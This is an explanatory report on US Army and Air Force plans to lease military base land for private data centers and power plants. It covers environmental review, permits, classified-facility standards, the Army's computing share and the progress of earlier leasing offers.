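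Turbines and cooling fans both make noise, and dry cooling needs more fans. In Granbury, Texas, a county constable repeatedly cited the operator of a bitcoin mine beside a gas plant in 2024 for exceeding the state's limit of 85 decibels. CyrusOne, the Army's choice for Dugway, wrapped the chillers at its data center in Chandler, Arizona, in sound-absorbing material after years of noise complaints from neighbors.

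Distance reduces noise more than anything else. Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a plant that measures 60 decibels at 400 feet would measure about 42 at 3,200 feet, roughly as loud as a library. Low hums carry farther than this rule predicts. Defense One notes that the Army has a lot of land out of earshot of homes, and that Dugway is an hour's drive from the nearest community. Joint Base Lewis-McChord is not as remote.

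### The environmental review, step by step

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Department of the Army's *Environmental Analysis of Army Actions (AR 200-2)* (2025) rescinded the Army's own rules for these studies because the White House had withdrawn the government-wide regulations they depended on. The Army now follows procedures from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

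The Army can publish a request for proposals without a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), because asking for bids doesn't commit it to anything. A lease may need one. The NEPA procedures exempt actions with "no or minimal Federal funding", and these projects must be viable without Army money, but the statute limits that exemption to non-federal actions, and leasing federal land is an action by the Army. If officials did decide that a lease was not a major federal action, they would write a short record saying so and the review would end, according to a Department of Defense memo (2026).

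The Army probably won't try this. Doran and colleagues note that it required developers in the January round to conduct NEPA reviews. It also attached its NEPA procedures to the June request for power plants.

The Army next checks whether the project fits a categorical exclusion, a type of action that normally has no significant environmental effects and so needs no detailed study. It can use any exclusion from within the Pentagon, adopt one from another agency or create a new one. The number available has been growing. The Department of the Air Force is adopting sixteen from the Energy Department, each with its own conditions. The Army has adopted another, which *Department of the Army adopts DOE categorical exclusion* describes as a way to speed up advanced nuclear reactors. Modern Action's *Notice of Adoption of Categorical Exclusion Under Section 109* (2026), which appears to summarize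 the same notice, is dated September 1. Two days later, the Pentagon approved new guidance on using exclusions, according to the Department of War's *National Environmental Policy Act* page.

An exclusion for a whole campus would be hard to justify. The Army's old rules excluded leases only if the use of the land would not change significantly, and building turbines and server halls in a forest or desert would change it significantly. Under the current procedures, officials must also check for "extraordinary circumstances", such as a project larger than usual for its type or possible harm to endangered species, wetlands or an area's only drinking water aquifer. They can still use an exclusion in these circumstances if they change the project or decide that its effects won't be significant.

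Officials can also apply separate exclusions to different parts of one project, as long as they consider the combined effects. A campus might get one exclusion for its reactor and another for its batteries. A reactor covered by an exclusion could receive less study than a gas plant, even though the public would probably worry more about the reactor.

**Choosing a short or a long study.** If no exclusion applies, the Army must prepare an environmental assessment or an environmental impact statement. Officials use an assessment, which is limited to 75 pages and one year, when significant effects are unlikely or uncertain. Projects likely to have significant effects need an impact statement, which is limited to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the project is extraordinarily complex. An official at about the level of assistant secretary has to approve starting an impact statement.

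The Army will most likely choose environmental assessments over impact statements. Under the procedures, officials should not write an impact statement where an assessment would do, and a developer can often bring the expected effects below the level considered significant by promising dry cooling or catalysts. PolicyRisk's *Army Replaces Its Environmental Rulebook With Pentagon-Wide Procedures* estimates that an Army assessment costs about $500,000 and takes six months to a year. A developer chosen in spring 2027 would therefore get an answer between late 2027 and spring 2028. An impact statement could take until 2029.

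The developer or a contractor it hires can write and pay for either environmental review document. The Army supervises, checks the work and takes responsibility for the contents, and only a government official can make the final decision. This saves public money, but the first draft comes from a company that wants to build, and the Army wants the power plant. Good reviewers can correct for that if the Army has enough of them.

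The Army must ask for public comments when it starts an environmental impact statement and answer the significant ones in the final document. For an environmental assessment, it may publish a draft but only has to post the finding of no significant impact, so residents might not see the study until it is finished. Under the old Army rules, residents usually had 30 days to comment on an assessment before the decision.

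Secrecy could further limit public review. The Army's first preference is data centers that handle top secret work, and the environmental review procedures exempt classified studies from public comment. Officials are supposed to move classified details to an appendix where practical, so the public can see the rest. A plant's water use and exhaust should rarely need to be secret.

The Army generally can't sign a binding lease until the environmental review ends. Before then, it may not take any step that would harm the environment or limit the choice of reasonable alternatives, and a 25-year commitment to one developer on one tract would limit that choice. The Army can still choose a developer and negotiate. The developer can draw up plans, apply for permits and, at its own risk, order turbines. Ordering early may be worthwhile because turbines take a long time to arrive, but a company that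 has spent $50 million on deposits will push hard for a quick approval.

### Permits still apply

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires the Army to study the environmental harm a project could cause, but doesn't prohibit the Army from allowing that harm. Other laws set limits on it, and they still apply to projects excluded from NEPA review.

| Effect | Main control outside NEPA | What it does |
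|---|---|---|
| Exhaust | Clean Air Act permit, usually from a state or local agency | Limits emissions and can require catalysts |
| Wastewater and runoff | Clean Water Act permits | Limit what the site can discharge |
| Filling wetlands | Clean Water Act permit from the Army Corps of Engineers | Can require a different layout or replacement wetlands |
| Protected species | Endangered Species Act consultation | Can change or block a project |
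| Pumping groundwater | State water law | Varies widely |
| Noise | Local rules and the lease | Often weak, and local rules may not bind a federal site |
| Carbon dioxide | Few limits | The Environmental Protection Agency proposed repealing its power plant limits in 2025 |

The air permit could affect the schedule most, because a company usually needs it before starting construction. The strictest federal permit generally applies to a gas turbine plant without a steam cycle if it could emit 250 tons or more of a pollutant a year. The threshold is 100 tons for many plants with a steam cycle, and it can be lower where the air is already polluted. Catalysts would keep the example plant's nitrogen oxide emissions well below 250 tons a year, so even a developer that cared only about speed would have a reason to install them.

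### Whether faster review misses harm

The Pentagon says it can speed up reviews and still follow the law. The Department of War's page says that modernizing NEPA "ensures compliance with environmental laws" while moving important projects forward. A separate announcement, *DOD Streamlines Environmental Reviews to Accelerate Infrastructure Projects*, promises predictable, consistent and timely reviews. The argument has some merit, because the old process could take years and both developers and neighbors benefit from knowing when to expect a decision.

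Critics think the speed of the plan has reduced scrutiny of it. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Agencies Significantly Narrowed NEPA Requirements, Changes Effective Immediately* lists the Defense Department among the agencies that narrowed their requirements under the National Environmental Policy Act. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom* argues that the drive to build on bases is overriding public concerns about environmental and health harms.

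The Army could comply with the law and still leave harms unexamined, because the review procedures now require less. Officials may consider the effects of other nearby projects but don't have to. A study at Tooele could therefore leave out the wells that supply the gas and CyrusOne's planned data center in the same county, even if both data centers needed the same scarce water. The Supreme Court supported this narrower approach in its 2025 *Seven County* decision, and the White House rewrote its guidance on exclusions in response, according to LexBlog's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions*.

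The critics' case is strongest on groundwater, noise and carbon, where permits offer the least protection. A short review is less worrying for exhaust, because the air permit requires its own analysis. The procedures allow the Army to publish each draft assessment for 30 days and to study the combined water use of projects that share a watershed. Doing both could answer much of the criticism at little expense.

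## What the data centers would be used for

The Army's November request describes two preferred types of data center but requires neither. Its first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses for Top Secret work, J News Network reports. Developers would build them to ICD 705, the US intelligence community's standard for buildings that handle highly classified information. Its second preference is for commercial hyperscale facilities for artificial intelligence and high-performance computing, with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.15 or less.

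The ranking of uses seems to have changed. The U.S. Army described only commercial data centers in its January notice and said it wanted to maximize its financial return. By June, Col. Oliver was telling Defense One about a campus with a commercial side, a classified military side and a power plant. In November, the classified side ranked first.

A classified campus has few possible customers, so it will probably be smaller than a commercial one and its developer will offer less for the land. If the Army gets a classified bid and a commercial bid for the same base, it will have to decide how much rent to give up for classified space.

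### What ICD 705 requires

The Intelligence Community's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, sets uniform physical and technical security rules for these facilities. Compartmented information is intelligence that agencies divide so that even people with a Top Secret clearance see only the parts they need. Builders use the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's detailed manual, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

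A facility built to the manual has walls that reach the structural ceiling, with no gap above the tiles. The main door has a high-security combination lock, and steel bars block any duct wide enough for a person to crawl through. Guards must respond to alarms within minutes, and people must leave their phones outside. In the United States, the construction companies must generally be American and their workers citizens or permanent residents.

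Computers also give off faint signals that spies can collect from outside the building, according to the Security Industry Association (2026), a trade group. A government specialist decides how much shielding is necessary. Metal pipes and cables can carry signals out through the walls, and an AI data center has many of both. Liquid cooling would probably be easier to protect than cooling with outside air, because a few pipes need smaller holes than a wall of vents.

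The ICD 705 rules are meant to stop secret information from getting out. They don't require a building to survive a bomb or an electromagnetic pulse, so the Army may mean something more by "hardened", but nobody has reported what.

The reference to Top Secret work is also a little odd. Ordinary Secret and Top Secret information can be kept in a simpler secure space, according to a presentation by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024). Only compartmented information and special access programs, which cover things like secret weapons, need an ICD 705 building. The Army may want room for its most sensitive work, or it may be asking for a more expensive building than it needs.

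The extra construction cost is modest for a data center. Take a classified hall with 20 MW of computers on 80,000 square feet, and assume that the standard adds $400 a square foot:

extra cost = 80,000 × $400 = $32 million

Without these features, the building would cost about $240 million, at $12 million per megawatt, and the computers perhaps $600 million more. The security features therefore add about 4 percent to the total cost.

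Delay could cost more than the extra construction. At the earlier assumption of $10 million in revenue per megawatt each year, a hall that waits six months for approval would lose $100 million, three times as much. Bonham and Brown's article for military engineers, *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, calls design and accreditation "a complex and exacting process". Even after officials approve the building, its computer systems need a separate authorization before they can hold classified data.

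In January 2025, the Director of National Intelligence ordered all compartmented and special access facilities in the country to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association. Developers on the nine bases could be competing for specialist builders and inspectors in 2028 with operators of other facilities trying to meet that deadline.

### Who could fill a classified campus

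To open one of these buildings, a company needs a US government sponsor, usually through a contract, according to *An overview of what’s required*, a guide from the builder Adamo Security. The sponsor shows that the company needs access to classified information and helps with the design. Without a sponsor, the building can't legally hold classified files, even if it meets the standard.

In the usual order of work, according to a presentation by SAME (2026), an agency starts with a proven need and a sponsoring official, followed by a risk assessment, a construction security plan, a checklist on emissions and approval of the concept. The agency then writes a request for proposals. The Army has published its request for land leases first. It may already have sponsors it hasn't named, or it may intend to find them after it chooses developers.

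Either way, the preference conflicts with the Army's rule that projects must be viable without its help, because the project the Army most wants is also the one that most needs a government customer, and the Army won't promise to be one.

A few kinds of bidder could accept this arrangement. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle places on a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which covers work up to Top Secret. Such a company can move existing government customers into a new building. A developer could also seek customers outside the Army, since the Intelligence Community's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2010) is meant to let intelligence agencies use each other's accredited facilities.

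Private customers probably couldn't fill the gap. AI companies worry about spies stealing their models and might pay more for a building with thick walls and guards. But they would want their own engineers, including foreign ones, to come and go, and most could get nearly the same protection in an ordinary data center for less money.

An isolated campus also wastes computing capacity because its owner can't rent classified machines to the public when they are idle, as a normal cloud company can with its chips at night. If the 20 MW hall is half empty, its owner forgoes $100 million a year.

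The hyperscale option has none of these problems. Cloud and AI companies would rent the data centers to train and run models, and research groups or manufacturers might use them to simulate weather or aircraft. None of these customers needs a security clearance. Banks will finance this option most readily, so the Army is more likely to get its second preference than its first. It might also get a large commercial campus with a small classified hall beside it. Revenue from the commercial campus could then keep the developer in business even if the classified customer never came.

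### How the two sides would share a site

Oliver described a mixture of uses, and the U.S. Army lists data centers among the "dual-use projects" it wants on leased land. He expects a campus where the Army can also work. He told Defense One that "our data centers are not going to be just big buildings" run by ten people in the middle of nowhere.

The classified side would need its own building and network, with no connection to the commercial machines. Data would reach other classified sites over encrypted lines. Files from outside would come in through a tightly controlled gateway, often one that physically allows traffic in only one direction.

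The two sides would probably still share a power plant. A hacker who shut down the turbines from the commercial side could turn off the computers that hold secrets, even without being able to read them. The plant's control system therefore needs nearly as much protection as the classified network.

A classified hall would also need more backup power, because the Army would be willing to switch off a commercial tenant's computers in a blackout but would want to keep its own running. In the example from the power section, a tank of 780,000 gallons of diesel runs a 40 MW base for 14 days. The 20 MW hall would draw another 23 MW at the target PUE, which would cut that to about nine days. To run both the base and the hall for two weeks, the Army should ask for about 450,000 more gallons.

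Staff would need different levels of access for the commercial buildings and the classified hall. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the Air Force plans to move the base fence where it can, so that workers can reach its tenants' data centers without passing through base security. Elsewhere, they will have to meet the base's security requirements. The Army could do the same for the commercial buildings. Workers in the classified hall would need clearances, which can take well over six months. Fort Bragg has an advantage because many people who leave its special operations units already have clearances. Fort Bragg's small parcels would also be less of a problem for a 20 MW hall than for a hyperscale campus.

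A company needs its own security clearance to handle classified work, and the Pentagon will refuse one to a foreign-controlled company unless the owners give up their say over that work. Investment funds, which have been keen bidders, often manage money for foreign pension plans and governments, but this is usually acceptable if those investors have no control.

The commercial side has fewer rules. Foreign customers who rent computing over the internet never come near the base, but those who install their own machines in the building send technicians, who could watch aircraft or plant a listening device. Over this concern, President Biden ordered the Chinese-owned company MineOne in May 2024 to sell a bitcoin mine less than a mile from a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The Army could avoid the problem by forbidding foreign customers to bring their own equipment, though it would collect less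 rent.

In January the Army required bidders to submit a security plan covering cyber, physical and supply chain risks, DefenseScoop reports. The supply chain risks will probably get less attention than they deserve. In 2024 the utility Duke Energy agreed to remove Chinese-made batteries from a site it leased at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina, after members of Congress objected. Most of the proposed power plants will probably need batteries too, and a developer who picks the cheapest ones could have to replace them.

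The procurement rules on cybersecurity, incident reports and audits that Doran and colleagues describe may not cover computing that the Army receives as rent instead of buying, so the Army may have to write those duties into the lease.

### How much computing the Army would get

The Army has never given a figure. When it chose Carlyle and CyrusOne in March, it said the projects would improve computing "for the warfighter", and Secretary Driscoll called AI "a force multiplier". Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) linked the plan to the armed forces' growing need for AI computing.

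The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army will receive a "dedicated portion" of each data center's computing in exchange for the lease, and would use it for AI-driven weapons systems and decision-making platforms. The companies had only begun to negotiate when the report came out in April, so this arrangement is best read as the Army's intention.

The size of that portion matters a lot. The table applies the report's earlier assumptions to a campus with 200 MW of computers, where each AI chip draws 1.8 kW, including its share of the other equipment. The uses listed in the table are rough estimates.

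| Army's share | Power | AI chips | Value a year | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The $231,000 minimum rent from the earlier example | 0.023 MW | 13 | $231,000 | Run a large model for a few hundred people at once |
| 1 percent of the campus | 2 MW | 1,100 | $20 million | Run a large model for tens of thousands of people at once |
| 10 percent of the campus | 20 MW | 11,000 | $200 million | Train a model on the scale of the original GPT-4 in about a month |

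If the Army accepts only the minimum rent required by law, it gets 13 chips, a fraction of a rack. One percent of the campus is worth about 87 times that rent. The main thing to look for in the first signed lease is whether a developer would give the Army that one percent in return for 25 years' use of the land and a quicker start.

With one percent of the data centers' computing capacity, the Army could search intelligence reports, plan supplies or sort through drone video. That capacity would be less useful for weapons in the field, which can't rely on a long-distance link that an enemy may jam. Engineers would train the weapons' software in the data centers, and each weapon would run a smaller version on its own chips.

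The Air Force, by contrast, says data centers on its bases "will primarily support commercial use", and it neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use of them. A unit that wanted to rent space would sign a separate agreement outside the lease. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF exploring lease opportunities for data centers in Alaska* also describes the projects as being for commercial use.

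The Army and the Air Force are acting on the same 2025 executive order, and the Air Force needs computers for AI at least as much as the Army does. The Air Force has evidently concluded that it can lease out land for money and get its computing elsewhere, so a data center on a base isn't necessarily a military asset. That doesn't prove the Army wrong, since the Army has now put classified work first and the Air Force hasn't.

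### What a base adds that a cloud contract does not

The best argument for building on a base applies to classified work. The ICD 705 rules give a building credit for the layers of protection around it, and a guarded military base is one of the standard examples, so the builder can often use a lighter wall. Distance also makes stray signals harder to intercept. A spy half a mile away, outside the fence, can pick up much less than one across the street.

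The Army could lose this benefit if a campus is outside the base's security perimeter. Civilian staff could reach the campus more easily, but it would be almost an ordinary data center on land leased from the military. The sensible layout puts the commercial buildings outside the perimeter and the classified hall inside it.

A base also has armed guards, and federal law allows the military to disable threatening drones over some of its bases. A private data center generally can't legally jam or shoot at them. Commercial tenants could also benefit from this protection if their buildings are close enough for the Army to cover.

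Physical security on a base does not stop attacks over the network. In July 2025 the news organization ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to check their work. Microsoft stopped the practice. The engineers could have had the same access if the servers had been on an Army base such as Fort Hood.

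A fence also doesn't stop insiders. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents online in 2022 and 2023, took them from a secure facility on a guarded base in Massachusetts. He had a security clearance and worked in the facility.

Putting the data centers close to soldiers has almost no benefit. Fort Bragg is about 270 miles from the large cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, and the round trip by fiber takes roughly four milliseconds, a delay few Army users would notice. For troops in Europe or the Pacific, a data center in Utah is no better than one anywhere else in the country.

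The Army can already buy classified computing. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including Top Secret work. A cloud contract lets the Army start small, get newer chips as they come out and leave if the service is poor. With a share of one campus, the Army would be limited to the hardware the tenant installs, unless the lease requires upgrades.

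The lease instead offers the Army computing that it doesn't have to pay for out of its budget. That reason is financial, and it would apply equally to other benefits provided on the same terms, such as electricity or building repairs.

Supporters also argue that the data centers would help the country compete with others in AI. Waldemar Szlezak of the investment firm KKR, a part-owner of CyrusOne, said in the U.S. Army's March announcement that the speed of building will largely determine who leads in AI. If he is right, the country benefits from any large data center that opens sooner, and Army land helps only if it is quicker to build on than private land with a good power line.

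## What became of earlier offers of base land

The Army has tried once before to lease land for data centers, at four bases. About eleven months after that round opened, it had chosen developers for two of the bases but had not confirmed a lease with either developer. The Air Force started earlier and appears to have no developers yet.

### The first data center round

The first request offered land at Fort Hood, Fort Bragg, Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. The Texas Tribune (2026) dates it to December 2025, but DefenseScoop, which reviewed the documents, says the Army published it in January 2026. Both could be right if the Army dated the document before posting it, as it did in November.

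The terms required bidders to provide at least 100 MW of on-site power and to take on the utilities, access roads, parking, fencing, and police and fire protection, according to Strategic Partnerships. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop that a signed lease would be the first for a data center on any Army base.

Bids were due on February 23. On March 26 the Army conditionally selected Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss and CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway. Driscoll called the announcement "the first of many, many projects" he hoped to make, according to Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers*.

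Neither Fort Hood nor Fort Bragg got a developer, and the Army offered their land again in November. Their land was less attractive. Fort Hood had about 207 acres, less than a sixth of the Fort Bliss tract, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. It was also within half a mile of homes and businesses, according to contracting documents described in *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026). Several of the Fort Bragg parcels were just as close to civilian housing. But nearby homes can't fully explain the lack of a developer, because the Fort Bliss tract also borders a residential area.

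Bisnow, citing the Financial Times, puts the expected cost of each project at $2 billion. That is too little for the campus the Army has since described at Fort Bliss, which would draw 3 gigawatts. Meta is building a data center nearby that will cost $10 billion and eventually need 1 gigawatt. At that price, 3 gigawatts would cost $30 billion and $2 billion would pay for about 200 megawatts, so the $2 billion is probably the price of a first phase.

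### Fort Bliss and Carlyle

David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy under secretary, gave reporters the fullest account of the Fort Bliss plan on April 22. He wanted about 100 megawatts of computing running by the end of 2027 and said the complex would need 3 gigawatts by 2029. The local utility, El Paso Electric, can generate about 2.9 gigawatts, and its customers have never used much more than 2.3 gigawatts at once. Carlyle would use most of the data center for its own business, with a more secure portion for the military.

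Fitzgerald's date, the end of calendar 2027, was a little later than the official one. In its March announcement, the U.S. Army projected that the Fort Bliss data center would begin operating in fiscal 2027, which ends on September 30, 2027. He may have been speaking loosely, or the schedule may have slipped by three months in the four weeks after the announcement.

The power plan doesn't fit either date. Jeff Waksman, an assistant secretary of the Army, told the same reporters that combined-cycle gas turbines were the "most likely" source of electricity. These large turbines, which use a steam cycle, now take five to seven years to arrive. Unless Carlyle already has a place in a manufacturer's queue, they won't be running in 2027 and probably won't supply 3 gigawatts in 2029.

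The other two large projects in the area plan to avoid the turbine queue. El Paso Electric plans to supply Meta from a 366 MW plant of more than 800 small gas generators. Oracle wants 2.45 GW of fuel cells for Project Jupiter, the campus it is building across the state line in New Mexico. Carlyle could do something similar for its first 100 MW, or temporarily buy that much from the utility. As of April, the Army hadn't decided whether the campus would connect to the grid or who would build its power plant.

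Even with the equipment in hand, capacity would have to grow unusually fast after 2027. Going from roughly 100 MW at the end of 2027 to 3,000 MW at the end of 2029 means adding about 120 MW a month for two years. The projected size may already have come down. In May, Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, referred to a project "approaching 2.5 gigawatts" in a letter to Driscoll (*Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, 2026).

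Her letter also says the Army planned to sign a term sheet with Carlyle, then start the environmental review almost immediately and finish it before the end of 2026. Escobar thought this was too fast, and pointed out that a meaningful review needs details about energy, water and infrastructure that officials were still calling preliminary. This is also a practical problem for the Army, because it can't calculate the exhaust from a power plant until someone chooses the plant, and a study based on guesses is easier to challenge in court.

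Plans for water were just as unsettled. In its request, the Army rated El Paso's water risk "extremely high". Fitzgerald promised that the project would be "water neutral", but the city's water utility, El Paso Water, had no details of how it would achieve this. In June, Defense One reported that officials were still studying the idea of data centers on the four bases.

Taxes are another open question for El Paso. State and local governments can't tax the federal land, but the leasing statute lets them tax the tenant's interest in it. The Texas Tribune reports that whether they can also collect property tax on the buildings depends partly on whether Carlyle or the Army owns them. A 1 percent tax on $2 billion of buildings and equipment would bring in $20 million a year, so both sides have good reason to argue over ownership before they sign.

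*New Mexico and El Paso Spent Millions on Climate Plans* (Mendoza-Moyers and Ratje, 2026) reports that by October, Meta and Oracle were building while the Army's project was still a plan. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both companies had announced their sites by autumn 2025, several months before the Army chose Carlyle. But the July 2025 executive order was supposed to make building on federal land faster, and there is no sign of that yet at Fort Bliss.

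### Whether Carlyle has a lease

The latest accounts conflict. EconoTimes reported on November 29 that the Army had not finalized a lease for Fort Bliss or Dugway. On December 7, In These Times wrote that the land at Fort Bliss "has been leased" to Carlyle, without giving a date or terms.

The Army, Carlyle and the Corps of Engineers, which conducts the lease negotiations, do not appear to have announced a signed lease. In These Times probably treated the conditional selection as a lease, though the Army could have signed one quietly in the eight days between the two reports. Just before the sentence about Carlyle, the article cites another reporter, Adam Gramegna, as saying that two of the military's proposed sites are "real deals". The second is presumably Dugway, where the county said in December that there was still no final deal.

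Neither article mentions a completed environmental review, which is normally required before a binding lease. Until the Army posts its finding or one of the parties confirms a signature, Carlyle is best described as still negotiating.

If the two sides signed at the end of January 2027, Carlyle would have eight months to meet the Army's fiscal 2027 date and eleven to meet Fitzgerald's. Companies have occasionally built this fast. In 2024, xAI got its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in about four months, but it started with an empty factory rather than a tract of desert like Carlyle's. Carlyle will very probably miss fiscal 2027, and 2028 looks more realistic even for the first 100 MW.

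### Dugway and CyrusOne

Less has happened at Dugway, at least in public. Banta (2026), in *The Army greenlit a large data center in Tooele County*, reported on December 6 that the county lists the project as conditional and says CyrusOne and the Army have no final agreement. The headline's "greenlit" therefore overstates the project's status. CyrusOne doesn't list the project on its website, and neither the company nor the Army answered requests for an update.

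The Army hasn't published a size for the Dugway campus. The only public figure, 500 MW, comes from the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a nearby tribe that opposes the project, according to KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal*. The tribe also expects up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. A 500 MW campus cooled entirely by evaporation would produce about 830,000 gallons a day, using the same calculation as the 200 MW example in the water section. If both of the tribe's figures are right, CyrusOne probably plans to remove most of the heat with dry coolers.

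Dugway has a much better chance than Fort Bliss of meeting its target. The Army wants it to begin operating in fiscal 2029, which runs from October 2028 to September 2029. Even if CyrusOne didn't sign until July 2027, it would have 15 to 27 months to build a first phase. According to an Army fact sheet, the environmental review will come before any work begins, so a delay in the review would shorten that time.

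### The June power round

The Army's June request for power plants at seven mid-Atlantic bases was open to almost any technology. Col. Oliver told Defense One before the request that the technology "could be geothermal" or a small reactor or gas turbines. Patel reported that the Army selected three developers for six bases in late September. That leaves at least one of the seven without a developer, and the Army doesn't seem to have explained why.

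The choice took about three months, probably because there were seven bases to judge instead of four and each bidder had to show that it could find a buyer for its electricity. Neither the Army nor the developers appear to have announced a lease or the start of construction.

Still, filling six of seven bases is better than filling two of four. Location probably helped. Maryland, New Jersey and nearly all of Pennsylvania are served by PJM, a regional grid operator that pays power plants just for being available. That payment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $333 for the year beginning in June 2027. At the higher rate, a 100 MW plant could collect up to $12 million a year before selling any electricity.

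Most of the nine bases in the November request are outside PJM, so a company that offers to build only a power plant there can't count on the same income. The June results are a poor guide to how many power-only bids the Army will get in January, but they show that developers will bid on Army land without an Army contract when the local market is good enough.

### The Air Force's offers

The idea of trading base land for backup power and computing predates the Army's program and the July 2025 order. In March 2025, Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Tucson, Arizona, posted *Commercial Data Center RFI* (2025), an inquiry about leasing up to 620 acres south of its flight line for a data center of 500 MW or more. The base asked for on-site generation that could supply it with 30 to 40 MW for at least seven days without the grid, and asked whether part of the data center could process data for the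 government.

This was close to what the Army asked for in November 2026, but with half the days of backup. Davis-Monthan considered taking its rent in energy equipment, though the Air Force later preferred cash. The base was only requesting information, and said it would not select anyone from the replies. The core parcel was 330 acres, and expanding the site to 620 meant including an abandoned landfill.

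In October 2025 the Air Force formally offered land at five bases: Davis-Monthan, Edwards in California, Arnold in Tennessee, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. More than a year later, none of the five appears to have a signed lease. An undated 2026 article in Wallstreetcn says most sites other than Fort Bliss and Dugway are still at the bidding or evaluation stage. In These Times counts at least a dozen bases that the military has identified for private data centers since about the end of 2024. It lists two "real deals", neither of which seems to involve an Air Force site.

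The third offer was the 4,700 acres in Alaska, at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson in Anchorage, Eielson Air Force Base near Fairbanks, and Clear Space Force Station in the interior. CoStar reports that bids were due on June 29. In mid-September, *Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026) still described the project as something the Pentagon wanted to build, with up to a dozen data centers near Anchorage, Healy and Fairbanks. If twelve data centers split the land evenly, each would have about 390 acres, close to the combined size of the three Fort Bragg parcels.

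The Air Force doesn't seem to have formally dropped any of these sites, so the reasons for the slow progress have to be inferred. The most likely reason is power. A developer at Edwards or Robins faces the same wait for turbines or a grid connection as it would on private land, and the Air Force also wants market rent in cash. Alaska also has an isolated electricity network, and equipment has to be shipped a long way. The cold air there lowers cooling costs, but cooling costs much less than power.

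### Energy Department land

The Energy Department began at about the same time as Davis-Monthan and had a similar experience. In April 2025 it asked for ideas about data centers on 16 of its sites, hoping construction would begin by the end of that year and computers would be running by the end of 2027. In July it chose four sites to offer first: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It started asking for proposals that autumn and was still choosing developers at the end of the year, its target for starting construction.

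The largest proposal on the department's land, SB Energy's 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio, is outside those four sites. It would be at a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth. Paducah also enriched uranium, and each plant used more electricity at its peak than many cities do, so both sites have high-capacity transmission lines nearby. An Army depot with a single 69 kV line, such as Blue Grass, has far less transmission capacity. A developer choosing among federal sites will seriously consider the old enrichment plants first.

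### From offer to construction

The table puts the military's offers in order, as they stood in early December 2026.

| Offer | Posted | Replies or bids due | Developer chosen | Lease | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force: Davis-Monthan inquiry | March 24, 2025 | April 24, 2025 | Information only | None offered | None |
| Air Force: five bases | October 2025 | November 2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
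| Army: Fort Bliss | January 2026 | February 23, 2026 | Carlyle, March 26, 2026 | Accounts conflict, and no party has confirmed one | None reported, first operation due in fiscal 2027 |
| Army: Dugway | January 2026 | February 23, 2026 | CyrusOne, March 26, 2026 | None by December 6 | None reported, first operation due in fiscal 2029 |
| Army: Fort Hood and Fort Bragg | January 2026 | February 23, 2026 | None, offered again in November | None | None |
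| Air Force: three Alaska bases | April 2026 | June 29, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Army: power plants at seven bases | June 15, 2026 | About two weeks later | Three developers for six bases, late September 2026 | None reported | None reported |
| Army: nine bases | November 23, 2026 | January 18, 2027 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |

The Army picks developers within about three months of the deadline, but negotiating leases takes longer. Carlyle and CyrusOne had been negotiating for more than eight months by early December, and neither had a confirmed lease. If the Army picks developers for the nine bases between mid-February and mid-April 2027 and their lease talks take at least as long, it won't sign the first lease before about November 2027.

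Construction would add years to that. Small gas turbines take two to four years to arrive, so a company that ordered them on signing would have power between late 2029 and late 2031. Fuel cells could bring the date forward to 2028 or 2029. These estimates are probably somewhat optimistic because they assume the talks over Fort Bliss and Dugway are about to succeed.

An older project suggests a similar pace. Hawaiian Electric runs a 50 MW power plant on leased Army land at Schofield Barracks, Hawaii, which can supply the base when the island's grid fails. The Army began the environmental impact statement in 2014, and the plant opened in 2018. The process took four years even though the plant is less than a quarter of the size of the 230 MW example, the tenant was an experienced utility, and the project included no data center.

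The next leases could go faster than the first. The Army now has a year's practice with the documents, and the Pentagon has cut back its environmental procedures. President Trump also signed a law on December 3 that overhauls federal permitting and could speed up data centers and pipelines, Banta reports. But permits are only one cause of delay at Fort Bliss, where the Army and Carlyle also had to settle the power source, the water supply and the terms of the lease.

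A tenant with a ready customer has an easier time. In January 2026 the Army awarded a contract to Hanwha Defense USA, a Korean-owned company that will invest $1.3 billion in a munitions factory at Pine Bluff Arsenal under an enhanced use lease, according to the Texas Tribune. The Army needs munitions, so Hanwha has an obvious buyer. Anyone who bids for land at Pine Bluff in January will have to find a buyer elsewhere, and may compete with the factory for electricity and construction workers.

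## Who can object, and what opponents and supporters say

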